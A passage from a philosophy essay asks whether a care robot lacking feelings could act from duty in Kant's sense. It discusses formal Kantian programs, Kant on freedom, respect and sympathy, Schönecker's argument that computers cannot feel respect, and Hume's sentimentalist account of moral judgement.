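This captures part of Kant's view, since the verdict depends on Bob's goals and not just on the outcome. But it is very demanding, and Bentzen and Lindner accept that a passenger would have to count the taxi driver's earnings among her goals. Kant does not need this requirement, because he asks whether the other person could agree to how he is treated. He can therefore allow the taxi ride, since the driver can agree to the fare, and still rule out deceiving the lender, who could not agree to that. The program,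 however, does not represent agreement.

It also doesn't directly yield a duty to help. If Bob lets Alice drown, he isn't using her for anything, so the program permits it. Bentzen and Lindner add a rule to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. They have no way to handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents, because he uses nobody and his laziness benefits him too.

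*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) combines logic with machine learning. Neural networks would supply the facts, and principles written in formal logic would supply the ethics. McDonald discusses three of these principles. First, it must be rational for the agent to believe that she could still carry out her plan if everyone with the same reasons did likewise. Second, it must be rational for her to believe that no alternative would produce more utility. Third, her plan must be compatible with other agents' plans. Stealing a watch fails the first test because shops would be too well guarded if everyone stole watches.

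McDonald argues that the principles forbid some innocent acts. Two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and one gets there first. Their plans were incompatible, but the quicker guest has done nothing wrong. The principles also allow some wrongs. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, as Kant himself says, so refusing to help passes the test about everyone's doing likewise. (Kant's objection is that we cannot *will* such a world. Olson's logic can represent this objection.)

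In another of McDonald's examples, everyone agrees that a self-driving car about to crash may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. The policy passes all three tests. McDonald thinks it is still wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as means, but this is not obvious. Under Bentzen and Lindner's narrow definition, the car does not use the pedestrians, because hitting them is not what saves the passengers.

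McDonald also doubts that machines can do what these principles require. They would have to judge what it is rational to believe, imagine a world in which everyone steals, and recognise persons, which takes ethical insight as well as good object recognition. The objection about imagination is weaker now than it was in 2022, because current language models can easily describe such a world. The objection about persons remains stronger. Bentzen and Lindner's program does not identify persons itself, but uses a list entered by the programmer.

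### Computing a verdict and willing it

Even if programmers solved all these problems, a Kantian could reject premise 2. To act morally, a machine that reliably worked out what duty requires would also have to do it *because* duty requires it. Singh's and Olson's formal versions of Kant show how easy it is to leave out this motive.

Singh defines willing a maxim as performing the act whenever the circumstances hold. This is enough for the universal-law test, which only requires working out what would happen if everyone behaved a certain way. But by this definition a thermostat wills "when the room is cold, turn on the heat", although it has no concept of a law to act on.

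Olson's duty to help has a similar problem. Olson uses the proof about leisure to derive that Karli must help someone. Read literally, though, the formula requires her to help someone *in order to have leisure*, because it keeps the purpose from the original maxim. A person who helped for that purpose would be like Kant's shopkeeper.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attacks philosophers who call an action free so long as its causes lie inside the agent, in her thoughts and desires. He replies that a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat, also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. Leibniz's "spiritual automaton" runs on ideas instead of springs, but Kant says it would be no freer than the turnspit. The care robot fetches the blanket because it represents the injured woman, but for Kant an inner cause of this kind does not amount to a will.

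A few pages later Kant writes that if everything we did followed from causes that reach back to our creator, we would be like a marionette or one of the automata built by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, and the last cause of our actions would lie in "an alien hand". He adds that such a machine could think, and could even be conscious of its own activity and mistake this for freedom. So learning that the care robot was conscious would not satisfy him.

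Near the end of the book, Kant imagines people who are certain that God exists and will reward or punish them. They would hardly ever break the moral law, but they would obey it out of fear or hope, never from duty. He compares their conduct to a puppet show in which the figures make all the right gestures but have no life in them. These people resemble puppets because they never act from duty, even though they have plenty of feelings. Kant can therefore agree with the critic that a machine that merely follows rules does not act morally, without agreeing that its lack of feeling is the reason.

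Manna and Nath apply Kant's distinction to present machines. They argue that a programmer picks a machine's rules because they will please its users, so its commands are ultimately hypothetical imperatives and its actions merely conform to duty. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a programmer's motive for installing a rule need not be the machine's reason for following it. Parents may teach a child honesty because honest children are less trouble, and the child may still grow up to be honest because honesty is right.

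Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker give a more careful argument in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They grant for the sake of argument that robots might one day match human intelligence, and ask what kind of Kantian will such a robot could have. It could hardly have a perfectly good will like God's, because its rules can lead it away from what is right. A self-driving car, for instance, may have to weigh the rule that protects human life against a rule about passengers' comfort.

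A robot's will would therefore have to be more like a human being's. That requires autonomy, which Benossi and Bernecker interpret modestly. An autonomous being need not invent the moral law, but it must be the source of the law's authority over itself. They think that a robot falls short even of this. Whether programmers write the law into it or it picks up the law by learning, the law comes from an alien hand, and the robot seems unable to make it binding on itself. (They add that a humanlike robot would need certain moral feelings as well.)

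### Whether the reply counts against people too

The alien hand argument seems to count against human freedom too. Nobody chooses their genes, their upbringing or the laws of physics, and human brains are as much a part of nature as computer chips. Sanwoolu says that AI systems are not free because they cannot depart from causal determination, but the same seems true of the night nurse's brain.

Benossi and Bernecker acknowledge that determinism alone may not be enough to excuse anyone, citing a well-known example by Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has secretly fitted Jones with a device that will make him decide to do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so the device stays idle and he kills Smith for his own reasons. Many philosophers hold him responsible although he could not have avoided killing Smith. If they are right, a robot's inability to do otherwise would not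 by itself show that it is not responsible. But the example assumes that Jones has reasons of his own, and it is disputed whether the robot does.

Kant does not accept that determinism leaves us responsible in this way. He agrees that our actions, considered as events in time, follow from earlier events, and he says we could predict a person's conduct as reliably as an eclipse if we knew enough. But he thinks events in time are only how things appear to us, and that we may still be free as we are in ourselves. The marionette passage describes what we would be if the causal account of us were complete, and Kant denies that it is.

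Kant insists that we know nothing about how things are in themselves. If he is right, it is hard to see how he could rule out that the robot is free. An engineer can trace every step from the robot's camera to its arm, but on Kant's view a perfect neuroscientist could do the same for a nurse, and she might still be free. So knowing that the robot is a causal mechanism doesn't settle whether it is free.

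Kant thinks our awareness of the moral law shows that *we* are free. He imagines a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of death, to testify falsely against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. I can observe this evidence of freedom only in myself, and I assume that other people have it too because they are so much like me. It is much less clear that I should assume the same about a robot.

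In the *Groundwork*, Kant makes a claim more favourable to machines. He says that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is, for that reason, free from a practical point of view. It is bound by the same moral laws as if its will had been proved free. A woman deciding whether to visit her brother, for example, cannot settle the question by predicting what her brain will make her do. While she deliberates, she has to treat the decision as up to her and her judgement as based on reasons, not outside forces.

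A chess program chooses among possible moves, but this is not enough to meet the condition, because it can do so without any idea of itself as choosing freely and without regarding its evaluation of a move as justified. A language model can go further and write "I could leave her on the floor, but I ought to help". This is weak evidence that the model acts under the idea of freedom, because it learned from the writings of people who do, and we would expect it to produce such sentences either way.

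A more promising candidate would be a machine that could consider whether the rules it was given were good, reject some of them on reflection, and act on its conclusions even when its designers had hoped otherwise. If it had to regard its conclusions as its own to do this, Kant's claim in the *Groundwork* would apply to it. This leaves open whether a machine can respond to reasons in this way, and whether it would have to be conscious to do so. Kant gives no argument that a machine's material would prevent it from doing so.

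Benossi and Bernecker's conclusion is therefore stronger than their argument justifies. At one point they call it impossible to regard robots as rational agents, and at another they say we have no idea what it would take to build one that met Kant's standard. Their argument supports the second claim better than the first, but the second is enough to cast doubt on premise 2. The critic has to show that a robot without feelings could do its duty because it is a duty, and a program that returns correct verdicts does not show this.

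### Whether anyone should build a Kantian agent

According to White's *Autonomous Reboot*, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that engineers who try to build a machine with Kantian autonomy face a dilemma. If they fail, the machine will always need human direction and will not be a moral agent of Kant's kind. If they succeed, they will have broken Kant's own law by creating an autonomous being merely as a means to their purposes. They would also owe it the respect and rights they owe one another, which Tonkens assumes they do not want to grant to a machine.

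Tonkens also argues that the engineers' aim conflicts with Kant, because they want a machine that always acts ethically, while a Kantian agent has to be free enough to act wrongly sometimes. He gives the example of a military robot that cannot hold its fire once it has received a sound order to shoot. This reliability makes the robot useful, but Tonkens also takes it as a sign that the robot is not free.

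White takes the opposite view, that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines, and compares engineers to parents, who are answerable for how their children turn out. The comparison suggests a simpler answer to the charge of using the machine. Parents who have a child partly in the hope that she will take over the farm do not treat her merely as a means if they also raise her for her own sake and let her leave when she wants to. By the same standard, the makers of a Kantian care robot would wrong it by keeping it in the nursing home against its will, but not simply by having had a use for it in mind.

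This answer makes robots a poor investment, because they would be allowed to resign. Benossi and Bernecker argue more generally that the closer robots come to being persons, the less we may use them for the dull and dangerous jobs we wanted them to do. They think we may prevent robots from becoming persons, as long as we do so with respect for human life and rational nature. This seems more plausible than White's view that we have a duty to create such robots, since we can't wrong a robot that never exists.

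Tonkens's worry about success does not help refute premise 2. It is a reason for engineers not to build a robot that could act from duty, and it presupposes that they might be able to build one.

### Kantian rules without Kantian agents

Many people who want to build Kantian rules into machines do not aim to make the machines Kantian agents. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack free will and autonomy, but argues that they can still follow Kantian rules. We already judge some things by how well they perform without praising or blaming them. If banking software overpays someone, or a sniffer dog misses a suitcase full of drugs, the result may be serious, but neither has behaved immorally. Similarly, a care robot could meet or fail to meet a Kantian standard without being a moral agent. Manna and Nath reach a similar position, describing a machine that performs Kantian acts because they are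 useful.

Sanwoolu recommends the universal-law formula for machines because the other formulas refer to rational nature and the will, which machines lack. Kant held that the formulas are versions of a single law, so using only one should lose nothing. That may be true of the formulas as he understood them, but their formal versions can give different results. Bentzen and Lindner's program forbids Bob to give Alice flowers just to please Celia. Olson's logic would presumably allow it, since flowers would still please people if everyone gave them for such reasons. Engineers, rather than a program, would have to decide which version was right.

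The thesis *Rightful Machines* suggests holding machines such as self-driving cars to Kant's standard of justice instead of his ethics. For Kant, an act is just if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. This standard suits machines better because it concerns what we do to one another, not our motives. A driver who stops at a red light only because she fears a fine has done everything justice requires, and a car can do the same without having any motive.

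If machines can follow Kantian rules without being Kantian agents, the critic's argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "recognising what duty requires and doing it for that reason". The phrase could mean computing the right verdict and then producing the matching behaviour. A robot could do that, but premise 1 would then be false, because Kant asks for more. If the phrase instead means willing the act because it is right, premise 1 is a fair statement of Kant's view, but nobody has shown that a robot could do this.

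The critic can get round this by changing the example to a robot that has a will, gives itself the moral law and helps the woman because it is right, but still feels nothing. Premise 2 is then true by stipulation, unless Kant thinks such a being is impossible. But premise 3 becomes less obvious. We may refuse to give the care robot credit because we naturally picture a device that carries out instructions. We may want to give some credit to a being that thought about what it owed the woman, could have left her there, and stayed because leaving would have been wrong. Anyone who still refuses must be objecting to its lack of feeling, and will have to explain why the same lack of sympathy does not count against Kant's cold man.

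## Whether Kantian morality itself requires feeling

The cold man lacks sympathy, but Kant thinks that he, like every human being, feels respect for the moral law. If nobody can act from duty without this respect, a Kantian can give the cold man moral credit and deny it to a robot that feels nothing. The critic would then be wrong to infer from Kant's remarks about sympathy that Kant thinks morality requires no feeling at all.

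### How reason produces respect

In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, Kant answers the objection that by appealing to respect he is hiding behind an obscure feeling. He grants that respect is a feeling but says that reason produces it through its own concept of the law, so we do not receive it from outside. He compares it to fear, because the law binds us whatever we want, and to inclination, because we impose the law on ourselves.

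The *Critique of Practical Reason* describes how the feeling arises. We all have self-love, which here means the ordinary care we take of our own wants. Morality limits it but does not forbid it. We also tend towards self-conceit, which is self-love that claims to lay down the law. A self-conceited man on a train thinks that his wanting the last seat settles who ought to have it. *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware, 2014) compares this to the illusion that makes the moon look larger near the horizon. Our wants press on us first and constantly, so they loom large when we deliberate, and we mistake their size for authority.

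Recognising the moral law hurts self-love and self-conceit in different ways. Having to stand annoys the man on the train. If he also sees that he never had a special claim to the seat, he feels humiliated, and Ware describes this pain as self-reproach rather than annoyance. But the law that humbles him comes from his own reason. When he sees that his wants have no authority, he also sees that he can act independently of them, and he thinks more highly of himself as a result. Respect includes both this feeling and the humiliation.

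Kant describes a man who has wronged someone he dislikes, though nobody else knows he is at fault. Vanity, selfishness and dislike all count against confessing, yet he finds that he can disregard them, admit the wrong and offer to make up for it. Few of us can remember the moral law humbling and uplifting us in quite this way. Ware replies that Kant is working out what any being with both reason and feelings must feel, not generalising from what people report. This reply is only half satisfying, because if everyone must have this feeling, people ought to experience it fairly often.

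Kant does not count respect as an inclination because respect follows from recognizing the moral law. An inclination comes before the decision to act, as when someone who likes wine finds the taste agreeable, forms a desire for it and then decides to have a glass. Kant insists on this difference in order because, he says, if the law could move us only with the help of an earlier feeling, our acts would conform to duty but would have no moral worth.

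In his lectures, Kant called the explanation of how a mere thought can cause a feeling "the philosopher's stone". In the *Groundwork* he says that human beings cannot find this explanation, because we understand causes only within experience. He adds that a sceptic cannot show that reason is unable to cause a feeling either. Kant therefore neither tells an engineer how to build respect into a machine nor proves that it is impossible.

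### Whether respect moves us

Someone could agree that we feel respect whenever we act from duty but deny that the feeling plays any part in why we act. Ware illustrates the worry with a driver who would like to speed, sees a police officer and slows down. Holding back is mildly unpleasant, but the unpleasantness comes after he has decided to slow down, so it cannot be what made him do it. Respect, too, may come only after we have decided to do our duty, too late to be what moves us.

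Andrews Reath accepts something like this. On his "intellectualist" reading, recognising the law's authority is enough to move us, and the feeling is only the effect of that recognition on our inclinations. Richard McCarty, an "affectivist", thinks the recognition has to produce a feeling, which then helps to move us with more or less force. Ware agrees with McCarty that recognition alone is not enough, but he objects to treating feelings as forces that push against one another, because this leaves out how things look to the person deciding. He thinks the pleasure of self-respect moves her, and that it does not come too late to do so because it is part of her awareness that she can act on the law.

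Kant's text partly supports both sides. He says that the law produces a feeling that promotes its influence on the will, which is hard to reconcile with Reath's reading. But he also says that respect is not an incentive *to* morality, because it is morality itself, considered as an incentive. I think the affectivists have the stronger case about human beings.

Even so, Kant thinks the feeling weakens the pull of inclinations that oppose the law. A being without such inclinations would not need it. So the dispute matters most for a machine that has a will and some aims that can conflict with duty, but no feelings. Reath could allow that such a machine acts from duty, but McCarty could allow it only if something other than a feeling weakened the pull of those aims.

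### The feelings that obligation presupposes

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant lists four predispositions without which nobody could be put under obligation: moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings, and respect for oneself. Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure on noticing that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant says that there can be no duty to acquire these predispositions, since a person without them could not have any duties, and that we can only cultivate the ones we already have.

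Kant thinks that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling. Someone without it would be "morally dead", and his humanity would dissolve into mere animality. Nothing could count as a duty for him, which distinguishes him from a wicked man, who has duties and violates them. By this standard, a robot without moral feeling does no wrong if it leaves the woman on the floor and earns no credit if it helps her.

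For Kant, obligation depends on the capacity for moral feeling, which comes before the feeling itself. The feeling arises only when we recognise an obligation, since Kant also says that it is an effect of the law on the mind. This distinction resolves the apparent circle of an obligation that depends on a feeling it produces. According to Paytas (2015), in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, conscience judges that an act is forbidden, and a person with moral feeling then feels the constraint. Someone who could not feel it might make the same judgement but would not be moved by it.

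In a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant separates morality from intelligence. He says the most rational being in the world might reason very well about how to satisfy its inclinations as fully as possible without suspecting that there is a moral law that commands absolutely. If the law were not given to us from within, he adds, no amount of clever reasoning would bring us to it.

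The note counts against the expectation that a machine will become moral simply by becoming better at reasoning. But it does not show that a feeling is what is missing, because "given from within" could also mean given by a further use of reason. Unlike Kant's clever being, the care robot already has the rule "help anyone who is injured", because someone put it there, but it may lack any sense that the rule binds it.

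### Schönecker's argument from moral feelings

Schönecker turns this thought into an argument against artificial practical reason, in his own chapter of the collection by Kim and Schönecker. By practical reason he means a genuine power to know and to will the good. He thinks that the argument from freedom already rules out a computer's having it, but he wants an argument that rests on feeling:

1. Human beings do not always want to do what is right, so the moral law confronts them as a command.
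2. They grasp that this command binds them through the feeling of respect.
3. To have a feeling is to be in a state that is like something for the one who is in it.
4. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
5. A computer therefore feels no respect, cannot grasp that the law binds it, and has no practical reason.

In the second step, Schönecker claims that we know through feeling that we *ought* to do what reason prescribes. Reason itself determines *what* we should do by asking whether everyone could act on our maxim, and he thinks a machine might run this test. He does not claim that the moral law is valid because we feel respect for it. With regard to morality, Schönecker's computer would be like someone who knows the rules of chess and is watching a game. She can say which moves are illegal, but she isn't bound by the rules because she isn't playing.

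Schönecker relies partly on a footnote in the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that what I recognise immediately as a law for me, I recognise with respect. Schönecker also relies on what Kant calls the "fact of reason". Kant came to believe that nobody can prove the moral law from anything more basic, but that our consciousness of it is still certain. Schönecker infers that this certainty must come through a feeling.

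On the more common reading of Kant, we recognise the moral law through reason, as the name "fact of reason" suggests. Respect is then what a being with inclinations feels on recognising the law, and the recognition does not depend on that feeling. This reading can accept the remark in the footnote, because recognising something *with* respect need not mean recognising it *by means of* respect. A passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which Paytas quotes for another purpose, also supports this reading. Kant objects there to calling moral feeling a moral "sense" because feelings of pleasure and displeasure are merely subjective and yield no cognition, which is hard to reconcile with the second step.

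Schönecker could instead claim that respect is necessary to motivate us, even if it isn't how we know the law. That claim would depend on the affectivists being right, and his conclusion would then be about whether a computer can act on the law, not whether it can understand it.

### Whether a computer could feel respect

For the fourth step, Schönecker draws on the knowledge argument, which the philosopher Frank Jackson put forward in 1982. Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red. If so, the physical facts are not all the facts there are. The same reasoning applies to a description of what a mental state does, since Mary could have learned that from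 her books too.

Philosophers dispute whether Mary learns a new fact, or only gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red, or comes to know an old fact in a new way. Even if the argument works, it shows only that feelings are something over and above the physical and functional facts, not which things have them. Mary could also know everything about a frightened nurse's brain without learning from this what the nurse's fear is like. If complete knowledge of a mechanism leaves out whatever feelings go with it, we cannot conclude from complete knowledge of a computer that it has none. Schönecker's fourth step may be true, but it doesn't follow from the knowledge argument.

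A functionalist would reject the step for a different reason. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, and hold that different materials can play the same role. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes a creature withdraw, protect the injured part and avoid the cause in future. Respect would be the state that arises from recognising a duty and weakens the pull of competing aims. A machine with a state that played this role would have respect, even if it ran on chips rather than neurons. Schönecker would answer that a pain nobody feels is not a pain, and that the same holds for every feeling.

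This reply helps the critic less than she might hope, because she wanted a robot that acts from duty and feels nothing. If functionalism is true, a robot with the right internal organisation would feel something, so it would not be an example of morality without feeling.

Schönecker concedes that a computer might have feelings. If our minds evolved out of unconscious matter, he cannot rule out that a mind could arise from another complicated arrangement of matter. He considers it very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex and a computer is primitive by comparison. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. That comparison is unfair, and complexity is a poor guide to whether something feels, since weather systems are complex too and nobody thinks they feel. But anyone who claims that a present machine feels respect still has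 the burden of proof.

He also defends his argument by saying that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, and reason is not part of nature. The argument then depends on the one from freedom, and a defender of machines can answer it in the same way.

Feeling may also be necessary earlier, when an agent works out what a duty requires of her in a particular case. Kant points out that rules cannot tell us how to apply rules, because we would need further rules to apply those, and so on. At some point we have to judge that a case fits. Dunn argues in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* that we make this judgment by feeling. The nurse knows that she should help the injured. She compares this duty with something she could do, such as fetching a blanket, and a feeling that the two belong together ends the comparison.

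If Dunn is right, a being without feelings could know the moral law and still be unable to apply it. Schönecker considers, but declines to defend, a related argument that computers lack judgement because they have only rules. He suggests that what we call judgement might be a quick, unconscious weighing of considerations, which could itself follow rules. This seems right. The regress shows that some step must happen without consulting a further rule, but a machine can also take a step without consulting a rule about how to take it. Even if applying the law did require a feeling of fit, that feeling would be neither respect nor sympathy.

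### The holy will

These arguments all concern beings like us. A perfectly good will such as God's, which Kant calls a holy will, has no desires that could conflict with the law and therefore no duties. Kant also says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that we cannot attribute respect for the law to a supreme being, or to any being free from sensibility, because nothing in such a being obstructs reason.

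For Kant, a holy will is perfectly good but has no moral feelings, which counts against the view that he thinks practical reason always requires feeling. He requires human beings to feel respect for the moral law because they have inclinations, not because morality itself consists in feeling something.

Like a holy will, the care robot has no inclinations, so nothing tempts it to leave the woman and go for a smoke. Schönecker considers the objection that this makes the robot more like a holy will than the nurse is. He answers that a holy being wills the good, but a computer doesn't will anything. To will something is to be in a state that is about what one wills, and he denies that a computer's states are about anything. He admits that this is controversial, and that it is hard to say what acting for the sake of the law amounts to in a being without moral feelings.

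His answer does not need the claim about computers' states. A holy will cannot adopt a maxim that conflicts with the moral law. Lacking contrary desires is not enough to make a will holy, since a stone lacks them too. If someone installed the rule "take the patient's jewellery", the care robot would follow it just as steadily and be no more tempted to stop, because its steadiness comes from how it executes rules, whatever they are.

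Powers came closest to treating such a machine as a superior agent when he credited machines with an advantage over weak-willed people. The advantage is in conforming to duty, and it would be valuable on a nursing home's night shift. Whether it is also a moral advantage depends on whether the machine has a will. Without one, the robot falls outside morality, like the morally dead man. If it had a will and no aims that could conflict with the moral law, Kant would have to place it nearer to the holy will than to us. It could not act from *duty*, because duty would have nothing to constrain, but Kant could hardly count that against it.

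The harder case is a robot that has a will, feels nothing and has aims that sometimes conflict with duty. It might aim to keep its battery charged when the woman needs it to stay with her until the battery runs out. The law would be a command to this robot, since it would not always will the right thing. Kant gives no example of such a being. He assumes that whatever competes with the law in us does so through feeling, and that the law has to affect our feelings to prevail. If a robot's aims could compete with the law without any feeling, it is not clear why the law would need a feeling to prevail over them.

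### The duty to cultivate sympathy

Kant gives sympathy a place in moral life alongside respect. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that nature has made us receptive to other people's joy and sadness, and that we have a duty to use this receptivity to promote "active and rational benevolence". He calls this a duty of humanity because it applies to human beings as animals endowed with reason, not merely as rational beings. To fulfil it, he says, we should not spare ourselves painful feelings by avoiding sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where poor people live.

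Kant limits the duty to sympathize. He distinguishes the will to share in others' feelings, which is free, from mere susceptibility to those feelings, which spread among people like warmth or a contagious disease. He admires the Stoic who wanted a friend he could help, but who would say "What is it to me?" if he could not save that friend. If I catch the pain of someone I cannot help, two people suffer instead of one, and Kant thinks there can be no duty to increase the suffering in the world.

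One reason we might have a duty to cultivate sympathy is that duty alone, though it can move us, often fails to. Kant says that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish, and in his *Anthropology* he calls it a temporary substitute for reason. Marcia Baron objects that someone who looks for feelings to help her do her duty is treating duty as an insufficient reason, and will come to ask what else there is to be said for every obligation. Paytas thinks this objection goes too far, because a person who suspects that she will sometimes be weak can arrange a back-up without denying that she is free to do right. His own objection is that if sympathy is only a back-up, people need it less as they become better, yet most of us think that even the best people should have it.

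Another answer, which Nancy Sherman and Anne Margaret Baxley find in Kant, is that sympathy helps us see what others need. You may not mind harsh criticism, but if you are sympathetic you will notice that your colleague does. Paytas replies that we usually have to notice that someone is in pain before we can feel sympathy for her, so the feeling cannot be what reveals the pain. Nor does feeling sad about a friend's divorce tell me what would help him. Sympathy might still lead me to talk to him and find out, but then it works as a motive, and Baron's objection applies again. Paytas's reply seems hasty, though, because I may notice that a colleague is quiet, begin to feel for her, and only then look closely enough to see how upset she is.

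Paytas's own explanation is that people in need also need to know that others share their pain, and "an entire army of cold philanthropists" could not give them that. A woman who has lost her husband in an accident may well appreciate a neighbour who feels nothing but brings her a hot meal and condolences out of duty. But if everyone who came to the door felt as little, she would remain alone with her grief, however many meals she received. As evidence that Kant saw this, Paytas points to the prosperous man in the *Groundwork* who refuses to help anyone. Kant says this man will one day need other people's love and sympathy, and not just their money.

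This explains why even a perfectly virtuous human being should cultivate sympathy. It also shows why the care robot can keep the woman on the floor warm but cannot share her fear, though she is frightened and alone. The robot could say comforting things in a kind voice, and this might work for a while. But if she needs to *know* that someone feels for her, the robot could not give her that knowledge.

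However, this limits how much good the robot can do, and Kant does not make moral worth depend on that. He also calls the duty conditional. Paytas takes this to mean that we must use sympathetic feelings if we have them, since nobody can have a duty to feel something on command. The cold man should visit the sick and see whether any sympathy develops. If none does, he has not failed in his duty, and his help has the same moral worth as before.

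### Respect and empathy

That leaves respect as the feeling a human being cannot do without, and respect is not a kind of empathy. Kant says that we may love a horse or fear the sea, but we respect only persons. Yet he explains that our respect for a person is really respect for the law of which she gives us an example. When I meet a humble man who is more honest than I am, he writes, my spirit bows to him whether I like it or not. I need not share any of the man's feelings, and he may have no troubles for me to be concerned about. Conversely, the nurse can feel for a patient whose conduct gives her nothing to respect in this way.

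Of the four predispositions, love of human beings is the closest to empathic concern. Schönecker reads it as a love of delight, meaning pleasure in other human beings, and not as sharing their feelings. Kant adds that someone who does good to others often enough will come to feel this love for them. A critic who thinks that morality requires concern for others could argue that Kant's account includes some of that concern here. She would still have to show that an act done from duty needs this love as part of its motive, and Kant's cold man is supposed to be a counterexample.

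A Kantian who says the robot fails because it has no respect for the law is making a different objection from a critic who says it fails because it has no empathy, because the cold man has respect for the law but lacks empathy.

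## How empathy is said to ground moral judgement and motive

Critics who think the care robot fails because it lacks empathy usually draw on sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement or motivation depends on feeling, not on reason alone. Hume and Adam Smith developed its classic form in eighteenth-century Scotland. In the nineteenth century, Arthur Schopenhauer argued that compassion is the source of all moral worth, and the contemporary American philosopher Michael Slote bases his whole ethical theory on empathy.

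Hume and Smith both write of "sympathy", but neither uses the word for empathic concern. Hume means something closer to affective empathy.

### From a face to a moral judgement

When the night nurse finds the woman on the floor, she cannot observe the woman's pain directly. Hume says in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that we first know another person's feeling by outward signs such as the face and the voice, from which we form an idea of the feeling. We can form this idea from the causes of a feeling as well as from its effects. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, another section of the *Treatise*, he remarks that watching a surgeon lay out the bandages and heat the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation had begun.

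So far the nurse only has a belief about someone else. Hume thinks that an idea differs from the feeling it copies only in force and vivacity, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling. The liveliness comes from the nurse's awareness of herself, which is always vivid and spreads to whatever she connects with herself. She is connected to the woman by resemblance, since human beings are built alike, and by nearness. A family tie or a shared language would strengthen the connection. The idea of the woman's fear then becomes fear that the nurse feels.

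Hume explains moral judgement from the point of view of a spectator considering someone's character. If a stranger is generous, we think of the people who benefit, share their pleasure, and come to esteem the generosity that causes it. We approve of justice in the same way, through sympathy with the society that depends on it.

Hume then raises an objection to his own theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than strangers, and more with compatriots than foreigners, yet we esteem the same qualities equally in China and in England. He answers that we correct for our position by adopting "steady and general points of view", from which we consider how a person affects those who deal with him, whoever they are. We may feel more warmly towards a hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus in a history book, but we do not call the servant the better man, because we know we would feel more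 for Brutus if we were as close to him. We similarly judge a face to be just as beautiful at twenty paces, although it gives us less pleasure. Hume admits that our feelings often do not change with our judgements, and that sometimes we correct only our language.

The care robot can read the signs and classify the woman as being in pain. This probably doesn't give it an *idea* of pain in Hume's sense, because he holds that ideas copy earlier impressions, and a robot that has never felt anything has nothing to copy. Nerantzi similarly claims that nobody can understand harm without having felt pain. Even if we call the classification an idea, it cannot turn into a feeling. If the robot goes from 80 to 99 per cent sure that the woman is in pain, its belief is firmer, but it is no closer to sharing her pain. The robot therefore cannot take pleasure in a nurse's kindness, or approve of it in Hume's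 sense.

The robot might do well at correcting for partiality, because it has no friends or compatriots to favour and could work out how a trait affects everyone who deals with the person who has it. Hume says that when we blame a crime in history as much as one in our own neighbourhood, we mean that it would provoke equally strong disapproval if it were equally near. The robot could predict that disapproval in other people, but it would not feel any itself.

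Hume's account of sympathy explains approval better than it explains why people help. He notes that a badly planned house may displease him on its owner's behalf, although he would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Similarly, someone could share a little of the woman's fear, approve of the nurse who helps her, and walk on without helping. When Hume describes relieving people in distress, he says his motive is natural humanity, a kind of benevolence.

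### Whether duty can be the first motive

Decades before the *Groundwork*, Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, argued that duty cannot be what originally gives an action its merit:

1. When we praise an action, we are really praising the motive behind it, and the action is only a sign of that motive.
2. An action is therefore virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous motive.
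3. Nobody can do an action because it is virtuous unless it is virtuous already.
4. Its virtue must then come from some other motive.
5. So regard for the virtue of an action cannot be the motive that first makes it virtuous.

Hume says we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. He adds that if affection were not a parent's duty, caring for the child could not be one either. Kant would reject this because he thinks nobody can have a duty to feel affection on demand.

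Kant can also escape the circle. Hume's first premise is plausible as a claim about moral worth, but not as a claim about whether an act is right. Kant decides what is right by asking whether everyone could act on the maxim, so the nurse can see that she ought to help the woman without first asking what motive would make helping admirable. She can then help because helping is right. To rule this out, Hume would have to show that reason cannot settle what is right. He believes this, but his argument here does not prove it.

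Hume's treatment of debt also weakens his case against duty. He asks what natural motive a man has to repay a loan. Self-interest often favours keeping the money. Few people think of the public interest when they pay their debts, and a secret loan may not affect the public. Benevolence towards the lender provides no motive if the lender is an enemy, or a miser who has no use for the money. Hume concludes that justice depends on human conventions. He accepts that once people have grown up with these conventions, regard for justice is a good enough reason to repay. So on his own account, a large part of everyday morality works through something like a sense of duty.

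Hume allows for someone like Kant's cold man. A person who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and, from a sense of duty, act as a grateful person would, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. But Hume argues that this presupposes other motives in human nature, which give the action its merit. A man can act from duty without gratitude because most people are grateful and he knows what gratitude would lead them to do.

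Hume's ungrateful man can borrow the human standard because he minds being ungrateful. The robot works among people who help one another out of ordinary humanity, but it cannot borrow their standard in this way because it minds nothing. Hume also says that without pleasure and pain we would be largely incapable of desire or volition. He would therefore agree with the Kantians that the care robot has no will, though his reason would be that it has no feelings.

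### Smith's spectator

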